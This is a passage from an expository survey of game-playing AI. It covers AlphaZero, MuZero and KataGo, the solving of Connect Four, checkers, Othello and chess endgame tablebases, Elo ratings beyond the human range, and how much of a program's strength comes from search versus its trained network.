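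AlphaZero's training used 5,000 TPUs to generate games. In chess, it overtook Stockfish after four hours. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a 100-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 28 games, 25 of them with the white pieces, drew 72 and lost none.

Critics, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the match's fixed limit of one minute per move. Stockfish is built to manage its own time, taking longer on some moves than others, and a fixed limit prevents this. The critics also pointed out that the version of Stockfish was a year old and had only 1 gigabyte of memory for its table of searched positions, which was very little for 64 processor threads.

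DeepMind played a larger match under conditions closer to those of engine championships. Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the results in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
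| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| Implied Elo lead | 100 | 52 |

AlphaZero still won the second match clearly, but its lead was about half as large, so the critics may have been right that the first match overstated its advantage. It also won matches against a January 2018 version of Stockfish, against a Stockfish with a strong library of opening moves, and from the starting positions of the 2016 engine championship. The two programs still could not run on equal hardware, because AlphaZero was designed for TPUs and Stockfish could not use them.

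In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61 per cent against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

AlphaZero examined only 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. Silver and colleagues argue that AlphaZero's kind of search suits a neural network because averaging over thousands of positions tends to cancel out the network's occasional bad misjudgments. Minimax looks for extreme values, so it can carry the worst misjudgment to the root. Alpha-beta search can still work well with a neural network, since Stockfish combines them and now leads the AlphaZero-style Leela Chess Zero.

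### MuZero: learning the rules

AlphaZero learned how to play well, but its programmers gave it the rules, and its search used them to work out the position after each move. MuZero learned to predict the consequences of moves as well. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

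- The representation function turns what the program has observed, such as recent board positions or screen images, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The prediction function takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value.

To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies the representation function once and the dynamics function three times, without constructing the future board. During training, it takes a sequence of moves from a past game, predicts five steps ahead, and adjusts all three functions together so that the policies, values and rewards match those from the search and the actual game. The hidden state needs to contain only what is useful for these predictions and does not have to correspond to an arrangement of pieces. The game still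 supplies the legal moves in the current position, but inside the search the program depends on what it has learned.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, its learned model also worked well in searches of 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds.

The same algorithm learned to play 57 Atari video games, for which no simple set of rules was available for search. It scored higher than the previous best system in 42 of them. Search helped less in the Atari games than in Go, and the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. The 2019 version assumed that each action has one definite result and did not cover games with hidden information, such as poker.

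### KataGo and cheaper training

Few laboratories could afford to repeat these experiments. David Wu, who developed KataGo at the trading firm Jane Street, estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took 41 TPU-years. Facebook's open reproduction, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is about a fiftieth of the computation ELF used.

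KataGo saved computation partly by varying the length of its searches. Full searches produce better targets for the policy, but fast searches allow more games, which give the value network more to learn from because it learns mainly from final results and each game has only one. KataGo ran a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a fast one on the rest, and recorded only the full searches for training. At first the limits were 600 and 100 positions, an average of 225 per move, so the program could play about 2.7 times as many games as with full searches throughout.

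KataGo also trained more efficiently because its network learned to predict the final score and who would own each point of the board, as well as who would win. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. Comparing the predicted owner of each point with the actual owner traces the mistake to that corner.

Wu measured the effect of each technique by leaving it out of a two-day training run. The table shows how much longer it would take to reach the same strength without that technique.

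| Technique | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65 times as long |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs, such as ladders, and faster endings | 1.55 |
| Mixing full and fast searches | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's next move | 1.30 |
| Forcing some exploration, then removing it from the policy target | 1.25 |

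These factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short runs understated the gains, since several effects were still growing when the runs stopped, and attributes part of the remaining gap to differences in software and hardware. KataGo started from random play and used no human games, but it departed from AlphaZero's principle of using only the rules. Its ladder inputs, for example, supply a concept that AlphaGo Zero took a long time to learn. Some of the savings may be specific to Go. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which takes KataGo as its closest model, cautions that the best balance between more games and deeper searches may differ in chess.

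Later KataGo networks are much stronger but took much more computation to train. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that their training had taken over 15,000 processor-days by 2022, compared with 513 for the first run. It also showed that a specially trained opponent could beat these networks. According to KataGo's project page, a run that ended in June 2020 had already overtaken Leela Zero, the main open-source rival. Since November 2020, volunteers have generated the training games on their own computers. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) called KataGo the strongest open-source Go program derived from AlphaZero.

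By September 2026, volunteers had contributed more than 106 million training games, according to KataGo's training site. In late August the project began switching its self-play to transformers, the type of network behind language models, and a transformer is now its highest-rated network. The developers think training problems are still limiting the new networks' strength. The ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they don't measure KataGo's lead over other programs.

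## Solved games and strength beyond the human range

Ratings from games between programs show which program is stronger, but not how often the strongest one still makes mistakes. Measuring that requires comparing its moves with perfect play, in which neither side ever makes a move that worsens its result. Researchers have worked out perfect play for several complete games and for chess positions with few pieces. For other games and positions, they have to rely on indirect measures.

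### Three kinds of solution

An ultra-weak solution gives the result of the starting position under perfect play, but not a strategy for achieving it. In Hex, for example, two players each try to connect their own two sides of the board with a chain of stones, and one of them always succeeds. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy, because an extra stone is never a disadvantage. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy, although nobody knows what it is on large boards.

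A weak solution gives the result and a practical way to achieve it from the starting position against any opponent. A strong solution gives the result of every position that can arise. Games with hidden information, such as two-player limit poker, which researchers have nearly solved, need a different definition.

The difference between weak and strong solutions matters when a player blunders. A program that follows a weak solution of a drawn game never loses, but it may only draw against an opponent who has made a losing mistake. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, proposed a category in between, which covers every position that can arise while at least one player plays perfectly, and solved 6 × 6 Othello in this sense. An attempt to list every position on that board, as a strong solution requires, ran out of storage after 4 trillion positions.

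### Working backwards from checkmate

Retrograde analysis produces strong solutions by working backward from the end of the game. For example, chess has about 40,000 positions with a white king and queen against a black king. A program first marks every position in which Black is checkmated, then looks for positions one ply earlier, and so on. The table shows one small part of this process, with each square named by its column letter and row number.

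| Plies from mate | White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 0 | c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | b8 | White | The queen can mate on b7 |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | d8 | White | The queen can mate on d7 |
| 2 | c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | The only legal moves, to b8 and d8, both lose |
| 3 | c5 | h7 | c8 | White | The king can move to c6 |

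With White to move, the program marks a position as a win for White if at least one move leads to a position already marked as a White win. With Black to move, it marks a position as lost for Black only if every legal move leads to such a position. When a pass finds nothing new to mark, all the remaining positions are draws. The results are exact because the program never estimates a position's value.

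A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so chess programs have to solve endgames with fewer pieces first. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, which leaves the same number of pieces but one fewer pawn. Among endgames with the same number of pieces, programs therefore solve those without pawns first, then those with one pawn, then two, and so on.

### Connect Four and checkers

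In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to line up four discs wins. James Allen solved it in 1988, and Victor Allis published an independent solution 15 days later. The first player wins by starting in the centre column, but the best defence delays the win until ply 41, when the first player drops their last disc.

Since 1995, programs have been able to find the result of any Connect Four position in seconds by combining search with a database that John Tromp built. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes an 89.6 GB table that contains the result of every position and took 47 hours to produce on a single processor core. The method saves space by describing sets of positions with compact logical diagrams instead of listing each position.

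Checkers has too many positions for such a table. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that the game is a draw by searching forward from the opening position and working backward from the endgames. Their project began in 1989 at the University of Alberta, which also produced the champion program Chinook.

Retrograde analysis, working backward from the end of the game, gave the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. Compression reduced this database to 237 GB, or about 154 positions per byte. The part with up to eight pieces took seven years to compute and was finished in 1996. In 2001, newer computers repeated the calculation in a month.

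The team searched forward from the start of the game until lines of play reached the database. Captures are compulsory, so pieces disappear quickly. A central program chose which positions to examine, using proof-number search. This method estimates how many more positions it would take to settle each line and works on the line that needs the fewest. About 50 computers then searched the chosen positions, first with Chinook's alpha-beta search and then, if that gave no proof, with a program built for proving results.

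The stored proof contains about 10 million positions, each representing a search of roughly 10 million more. That makes about 10¹⁴ positions in total, or one in every 5 million possible positions. The proof can be this small because it needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, as in alpha-beta pruning. Without the database, even a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search would have examined about 10²¹ positions, by the team's optimistic estimate.

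Storing every line down to the database would have taken many tens of terabytes, so the team kept only the top of the tree. A user who reaches the end of the stored lines waits about two minutes while the program recomputes the rest. The team checked its results for consistency and had some calculations independently verified. It also argued that an isolated error 40 plies from the start would almost certainly not change the final result.

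### Othello

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour. The game has about 10²⁸ positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a weak solution in which perfect play leads to a draw.

The proof uses guesses to decide what to check, then checks it exactly:

1. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images as identical, and estimated their results with the Othello engine Edax.
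2. From these, an algorithm selected 2,587 positions. If the predictions for all of them were correct, the starting position had to be a draw.
3. For each of the 2,587, another algorithm looked 14 moves further ahead and selected positions with 36 empty squares, again using predictions.
4. Edax searched these positions to the end of the game. Where a prediction was wrong, the algorithm used the correct result to select more positions, and continued until there was nothing left to check.

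This took exact searches of 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in total. At the speed Takizawa reports, a single 3 GHz processor core would have needed around 1,300 years. Much of the time went on positions where one side seemed far ahead, which still had to be searched to complete the proof.

The paper appeared online without peer review. The blog post *Othello. Solved* (Computational Complexity, 2023), by a computer scientist who had written an Othello program in the 1980s, accepted the result but noted that nobody had yet verified it independently. In the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), one reader doubted whether Takizawa's modified Edax had switched off the shortcuts that can miss moves. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, replied that the standard version already switches them off in the final stage of a search. He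 then inspected the modified code and approved it because it changed only the shallow searches used to order moves.

Takizawa concedes that hardware faults are possible, but most of the computers had error-correcting memory, and the code and results are public, so this doubt has a good answer. Players had long expected a draw, as Yamana (2024) explained to Japanese readers in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, so few were surprised by the result. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) lists Othello next to checkers as a weakly solved game, which shows acceptance but does not replicate the result. A more lasting qualification is Takizawa's view that the solution only just meets the definition, because some positions still need a lot of computation during play.

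### Small Go boards

Nobody is close to solving Go on a full board, which has 361 points. In *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, Kharma and Schintke (2026) found exact values for boards of up to 30 points. Their program solved the 5 × 5 board in 16 minutes with six threads, while the previous best program took more than five hours.

The difficulty comes from a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. A move may be legal after one sequence of moves and illegal after another that leads to the same position, so a program cannot always safely reuse a stored result. Kharma and Schintke found that a stored proof of a win still holds if only the loser would have recreated an earlier board, because the rule just leaves the loser with one fewer option. The proof may fail if the winner has to make such a move. Reusing results under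 this condition reduced the search by a factor of about 6,000.

The value of a game can also depend on small differences in the rules. On a 4 × 7 board, Black can win all 28 points under a simpler repetition rule, but wins by only 12 under positional superko.

### Chess with seven and eight pieces

A tablebase is a database of the exact result of every chess position with a small number of pieces, counting kings and pawns. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first full set for seven pieces in August 2018. It covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions and takes up 18.4 TB, about a third of a bit per position, according to revoof in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, on the chess site Lichess. The work took five months and used several machines, including one with 384 processor threads. An earlier set from Moscow, finished in 2012, was several times larger but left out endings with six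 pieces against a bare king.

Some wins in these tables are far longer than expected. In one position, White needs 517 moves to force a winning capture, and the longest known forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. In a real game the 517-move win is a draw, since either player can claim one after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Guo and de Man's tables account for this rule by recording the distance to the next capture or pawn move instead of the distance to mate.

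Chess endgames with eight pieces have about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ possible positions, 90 times as many as those with seven. Kirill Kryukov, in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), counts 87 trillion positions in the largest type of eight-piece endgame, a fifth as many as in the whole seven-piece set. Marc Bourzutschky has nevertheless completed a useful part of the eight-piece set, which he and Niklas Fiekas published on Lichess. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same column, except when one side has only a king and one pawn.

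Neither of the facing pawns can promote without a capture, and a capture leads to the seven-piece tables. Bourzutschky could therefore solve these positions without the rest of the eight-piece set. Lichess' *Op1* explains that they make up only 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions but about half of those that occur in practice, because at least one of the eight original pairs of facing pawns often survives. The files take up 63 TiB, and the collaborators sent them across the Atlantic on three hard drives.

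In May 2026 Ronald de Man, who posts as syzygy, released a program that can in principle build all 2,520 eight-piece chess endgame tables on ordinary hardware (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). One of the first tables he made, for four knights against two rooks, took 5 hours 40 minutes. The largest tables without pawns would take about 12 days each, and the largest with one pawn about a month. He estimated the full set at 1.5 to 2 petabytes and did not expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030, mainly because somebody would have to store and distribute the files.

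The longest wins in chess endings had roughly doubled with each extra piece. The longest six-piece win took 243 moves to reach a winning capture and the longest seven-piece win took 517, which suggested about a thousand with eight. But Bourzutschky's early results, quoted by Rocky64 in *Eight-piece tablebases*, gave a maximum of only 400 for endings without pawns, and the longest eight-piece win found so far takes 584. Bourzutschky suspects that captures, which shorten the win, are harder to avoid on a crowded board.

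Tablebases will not reach the 32 pieces of the starting position. If a ninth piece also multiplied storage by 90, the nine-piece set alone would take more than 130 petabytes. A weak solution would need far fewer positions, and Takizawa speculates that chess could be the next big game to be weakly solved, though that might take a theoretical breakthrough as well as faster computers.

| Game | Possible positions | Result with perfect play | Solution |
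|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10¹² | First player wins | Weak 1988, strong 1995 |
| Chess, seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | Known for every position | Strong, 2018 |
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | Draw | Weak, 2007 |
| Othello | 10²⁸ | Draw | Weak, 2023 |
| Chess | 10⁴⁴ | Unknown, probably a draw | None |
| Go | 10¹⁷⁰ | Unknown | None |

### Ratings above the human range

Elo ratings are still the main measure of strength in unsolved games. The best chess engines are rated above 3,600 on lists such as the volunteer-run CCRL, while the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. These ratings come from separate pools of players, so they are not directly comparable.

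The Swedish computer chess association used tournament games between people and engines from 1987 to 1991 to anchor its rating list to human ratings, and in 2000 it lowered the whole list by 100 points to match them more closely. Direct anchoring no longer works for the strongest engines, because people lose nearly every game and such one-sided results give only a rough estimate of the gap. Testers can instead use a chain of matches, from engines weak enough to lose to people up to the strongest, but errors build up with each match-up.

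Another problem is that engines draw more of their games as they improve, which shrinks the differences between their ratings. If the better of two engines wins 2 games in 100 and draws the other 98, it scores 51 per cent, which implies a lead of only 7 rating points, even though it never lost.

Testers counter this with unbalanced openings, as in the TCEC finals. In a test that appears in *Tablebase suggestion*, Stockfish played 50,000 very fast games against a copy of itself with access to six-piece tablebases. The openings gave one side an advantage of about 0.9 to 1.2 pawns, and only 45 per cent of the games were draws. The results by pair of games were as follows:

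| Result of the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Each version won once | 8,300 |
| Both games drawn | 6,049 |
| One version won one game and drew the other | 10,378 |
| One version won both games | 273 |

The pairs in the first two rows favour neither version. The other 43 per cent are split almost evenly between the two. The tablebases added 1.3 Elo points, with a margin of error of 1.5, so they made little or no difference to playing strength.

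The choice of openings affects both the size of a rating gap and how easy it is to detect. If an opening is too even, both games end in draws, and if it is too one-sided, each engine wins once. With openings between these extremes, small mistakes change results, so the same two engines can appear much further apart than they would from the normal starting position. A 40-point gain in such a test is good evidence of progress, but it does not mean the new version would gain 40 rating points in ordinary games.

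### Odds matches, tablebases and error scores

Another way to compare engines with people is to handicap the engine. In 2007 the engine Rybka started every game a pawn down against the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest and won 5½–2½. In 2016 Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, 2½–1½, after giving up a pawn, a rook for a knight, or several opening moves. In 2020 Komodo gave up a knight and lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon.

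Odds matches test how well an engine exploits human mistakes as well as how accurately it plays. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so when it starts a knight down it may choose a line that loses slowly over one that is harder for a person to answer. Versions of Leela Chess Zero trained for odds games have since beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. Their success comes partly from a better model of fallible opponents, so odds results do not directly measure distance from perfect play.

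Tablebases can test moves exactly, but only in endgames. A move is a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Lichess cites a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi that ended in a draw although White had a winning position with eight pieces left. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, only one of Black's possible 66th moves would have held the draw, and analysts took about 30 years to establish this convincingly. Tablebases had only a small effect in the Stockfish test, which suggests that engines' mistakes with six or fewer pieces now seldom decide games.

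For positions with more pieces, analysts use a strong engine to evaluate each move. A common measure is average centipawn loss, where a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. If the best move is worth +0.50 and the player's move is worth +0.20, the loss is 30 centipawns, and the player's score is the average loss per move over the game. The measure has several weaknesses. Falling from +9 to +6 counts as a loss of 300 centipawns but hardly changes the chance of winning, and quiet games produce low scores because they offer few chances to go wrong. An engine that evaluates its own moves with the same search will find no mistakes, so the evaluating engine has to be stronger than the player.

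A perfect score is weak evidence of skill if the player has memorised the moves. At the 2025 World Othello Championship, Yusuke Takanashi and Shiku Shimomura drew a game in which computer analysis found no mistake by either side. Plowman (2025), in *The Catch-22 Perfect Storm*, thinks both had probably prepared the same line to the end. By the time each player realised how much the other had prepared, any other move might have lost the game.

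### When one number is not enough

Single ratings also fail when programs beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. For example, program A might score 70 per cent against B, B 70 per cent against C, and C 70 per cent against A.

A score of 70 per cent implies a lead of 147 Elo points, so the first two results put A 294 points above C. With that lead, A should score about 84 per cent against C, but A actually scores 30 per cent. If all three play each other equally often, the best fit gives them the same rating and wrongly predicts 50 per cent for every match.

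The ranking also depends on who else is in the pool, even if nobody's play changes. If nine more copies of C join, everyone plays everyone else, and identical copies score 50 per cent against each other, then B averages 66 per cent, each copy of C 50 per cent, and A 34 per cent. B comes first and A last, although A still beats B.

A table of results for each pair of players avoids this problem, and testers can look for cycles by checking whether the ratings predict the result of every pairing. But a table covers only opponents that somebody has tried. Highly rated Go programs have lost to specially trained opponents that weak human players can beat, and matches between conventional engines had not exposed the weakness.

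### How far the best engines are from perfect play

No one has directly measured how strong perfect chess play would be, and estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess ratings, compared human players' average error with their ratings and extended the trend to zero error, which it reaches at a rating of roughly 3,600. This assumes that the trend continues far beyond the players he measured and that mistakes by the engine judging the moves don't matter. The figure is on the human rating scale, so engines rated above 3,600 on separate engine lists have not surpassed perfect play.

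The gap between an older engine and a newer, stronger one gives a minimum for how far the older engine was from perfect play. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over its predecessor, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44. If those gains add up, Stockfish 17 was as much as 90 points below Stockfish 19, and at least that far below a perfect player who exploits mistakes as well as Stockfish 19 does. This method can't give a figure for Stockfish 19 until a stronger engine exists.

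From the normal starting position, the gap between an engine and perfect play may be small. If chess is a draw and an engine draws 90 games in 100 against a perfect opponent and loses 10, the opponent scores 55 per cent, which is a lead of 35 Elo points. If the engine loses half the games and draws the rest, the lead is 191 points. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because there is no perfect opponent to play.

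Perfect play doesn't have a single rating. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw is equally perfect, whether it sets the opponent a difficult problem or trades off all the pieces. Two perfect players could therefore get very different results against the same engine, and the one that chose simple positions might draw nearly every game, even against much weaker opponents.

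## Search versus the trained network

AlphaGo Zero and its successors can also play without search, choosing the move their policy gives the highest probability. This shows how much of their strength comes from the network alone.

### Playing without search

Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero's network at 3,055 Elo without search and the full program at 5,185 with 5 seconds per move. By the Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means the network would score about one point in 211,000 games against the full program. Nobody played that many games, and the estimate depends on results against opponents of intermediate strength. Even without search, the network was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui using search.

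The gaps in chess are smaller. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. The middle column of the table is for a player that uses the value network to evaluate the position after each legal move and looks no further ahead.

| Program | Policy's top move | One ply ahead | 400 simulations |
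|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. Leela's policy alone would score about 4 per cent against Leela with search. The gain from search differs between Go and chess partly because the amount of search differed. If AlphaGo Zero ran simulations as fast as it did in training, it had time for about 20,000 in 5 seconds. Draws also keep chess ratings closer together.

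### Learning from a searching engine

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to imitate Stockfish, and first circulated the results under the title *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. The resulting 15.3 billion labels would have taken a single processor about 24 years to produce. Each label is the estimated chance of winning after the move, so an advantage of one pawn, for example, becomes 59 per cent.

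The largest network has 270 million parameters, or adjustable weights. It predicts the label for each legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero solved with search. Only about 1 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it cannot have memorised most of the answers.

The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess, where Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster's rating at 2,730. Against other programs on the site, it reached only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups rarely meet and so their ratings are hard to compare, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The lower figure is better for comparisons with engines. In the tournament,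 Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move was rated 2,711, which is 412 points higher, so the network would score only 8 or 9 per cent against the engine it was trained to imitate.

Some of the network's failures come from how the team set up the task. The network receives only the current position, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The team made the program treat such moves as having a 50 per cent chance of winning, but it still could not predict a forced repetition.

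It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The labels fall into 128 bands, and the top band contains every forced mate along with any advantage of more than about 13 pawns. When several moves fell in that band, the program could switch from one winning plan to another and eventually fail to win. In one position it chose a mate in five over a mate in three. To prevent this, the team let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when both programs rated all of them as almost certain wins, so the program had some help from search in finishing its games.

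### Newer Leela networks

The Leela project's recent networks, playing without search, are stronger than Ruoss and colleagues' largest network and need much less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) both set that network's rating at 2,299, so their figures are roughly comparable.

| Network | Policy's top move | Evaluating every legal move |
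|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | – | 2,299 |
| Older Leela network, 195 million | 2,096 | 2,168 |
| Leela transformer of 2024, 243 million | 2,347 | 2,385 |
| Leela transformer of 2026, 191 million | 2,374 | 2,466 |

The 2026 network needs about a fiftieth of the computation that Ruoss and colleagues' network uses to choose its policy's top move, partly because it represents the board in a way that suits chess. Ruoss and colleagues' network reads the squares as a line of symbols, which places opposite corners as far apart as possible, even though a bishop can move between them in one turn. The Leela transformers learn which squares are related, and the 2026 version adjusts these relationships to the position. In a test with small networks, this approach gained 83 Elo points over simply numbering the squares.

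Some descriptions of these networks claim more than the ratings show. Bhaskar and colleagues call Leela's BT5 network near-superhuman without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) calls the earlier BT4 grandmaster-level and reports that the network beat a player rated above 2100 by 5–0. That match was short, and the opponent was well below grandmaster strength.

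A better network also strengthens the full engine, but by less. Without search, the 2026 network was 278 to 298 points stronger than the older one in the table. When Monroe and colleagues put each network into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games, the difference was 112 points, and it was still 105 with four times as much thinking time. Search seems to correct many of the weaker network's mistakes, although the two tests used different openings and opponents.

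Occasionally the network evaluates a position correctly when a very large search does not. In a game against Stockfish, Leela reached a fortress, a position in which the stronger side cannot break through the weaker side's defence. Monroe and Chalmers' network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8 per cent and put the chance of a draw at 76 per cent. Stockfish, after examining 11 billion positions, still rated Leela as losing by the equivalent of seven pawns. Searching deeper helps little in a fortress if the evaluation function makes the same mistake at the end of every line. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to illustrate their network's strengths, so it does not show how often such cases occur.

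### Exchanging training for search

A developer with more computing power can use it to train a better network or to search more during play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much of one is needed to replace the other in Hex. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training. Hex was convenient because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, which gave the ratings a fixed point.

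On the 9 × 9 board, a program trained with ten times as much computation could play at the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search computation. A program that had needed 64 simulations per move, for example, would need only about four. This substitution ends at a single evaluation, when there is no search left to remove. Jones had expected search to need much less computation than training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

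Training uses computation once, whereas search uses it at every move. Suppose training takes *T* units of computation and all the searching a program will ever do takes *P*. A version with ten times the training and a fifteenth of the search uses 10*T* + *P*/15 instead of *T* + *P*, which is less once *P* exceeds about 9.6*T*. By this calculation, extra training reduces total computation for a program that plays a great many games, while a program that plays only a few is better off with extra search.

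Jones's results also suggest that each doubling of search adds roughly 130 Elo points over the range where strength rises steadily. In that range, ten times the training computation adds about 500 points, and the estimate assumes that fifteen times as much search has the same effect. Each network's strength follows an S-shaped curve as its search grows from 1 to 512 positions. The gain per doubling eventually shrinks because there are few mistakes left for search to correct near perfect play.

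In Ruoss and colleagues' chess tournament, AlphaZero gained an average of 80 rating points for each doubling of search between one evaluation and 400 simulations, a range of 8.6 doublings. Leela, whose policy was already much stronger, gained 66 per doubling. These averages cover small searches and probably overstate the gain at championship speeds, where engines already draw most games from balanced openings. In Monroe and colleagues' matches, which used unbalanced openings, draws rose from 931 to 1,031 in 2,000 games when thinking time quadrupled.

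The way a program organises its search also matters. Stockfish was rated 2,711 when it searched each legal move separately for 50 milliseconds, and 2,935 when it searched the whole position for 1.5 seconds, about the same total time. In a single search, it can drop a bad move early and spend the time on better ones.

### Look-ahead inside the network

"Without search" means that no program outside the network examines future positions. The network may still do so within its own calculations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in a 15-layer Leela network. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

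In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square, which it updates at every layer. If it looks ahead, the list for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although the rook will not reach h4 until the third ply. Jenner and colleagues tested this in three ways:

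- They ran the network on a slightly altered position in which the solution no longer worked, and copied its numbers for one square into the run on the original puzzle. Across the puzzles, copying the numbers for the third move's destination in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Most other squares mattered much less.
- They found a connection in layer 12 that carries information from the destination of the third move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one number to zero had at least the effect of lowering the correct move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent. The network has about 1.5 million such numbers.
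- They trained a simple program to predict the third move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when it used a network with random weights.

The first two tests are more important because they show that the network uses this information as well as containing it. The evidence covers only difficult puzzles that the network solved, and follows a single line of play in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this evidence to the fifth and seventh plies, though the signal at the seventh was weak. Cruz also found that, in a set of 609 puzzles with alternative lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it considers more than one continuation.

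This internal look-ahead is more limited than an engine's search. The network has the same 15 layers for every position, whereas an engine can keep searching when a position is difficult. Adding layers does not necessarily help. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of a small network while keeping its number of parameters fixed, puzzle accuracy peaked at 16 layers and was slightly lower at 32.

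### Can a network absorb search?

Every chess and Go network tested here plays much better with search, which could mean that search is indispensable. The results also support the view that a network can absorb search, given enough training and a suitable design. Networks trained explicitly to reproduce what a search would find are the best test of whether this is possible.

The 2026 Leela network supports the second reading. It learned from games in which an earlier network searched 600 positions per move. When it evaluates each legal move without looking further, it is rated 2,466, almost the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (2,470), and it uses about a fifth of the computation. The ratings come from different tournaments, so the comparison is approximate, but the newer network apparently does without most of the search the older program needed. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a language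 model in a similar way, repeatedly teaching it the results of its own searches.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a limit to this in the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. They worked out which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the correct move had it stopped at an earlier layer, but its final choice was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, and 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice. In about two thirds of them, the network played a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture.

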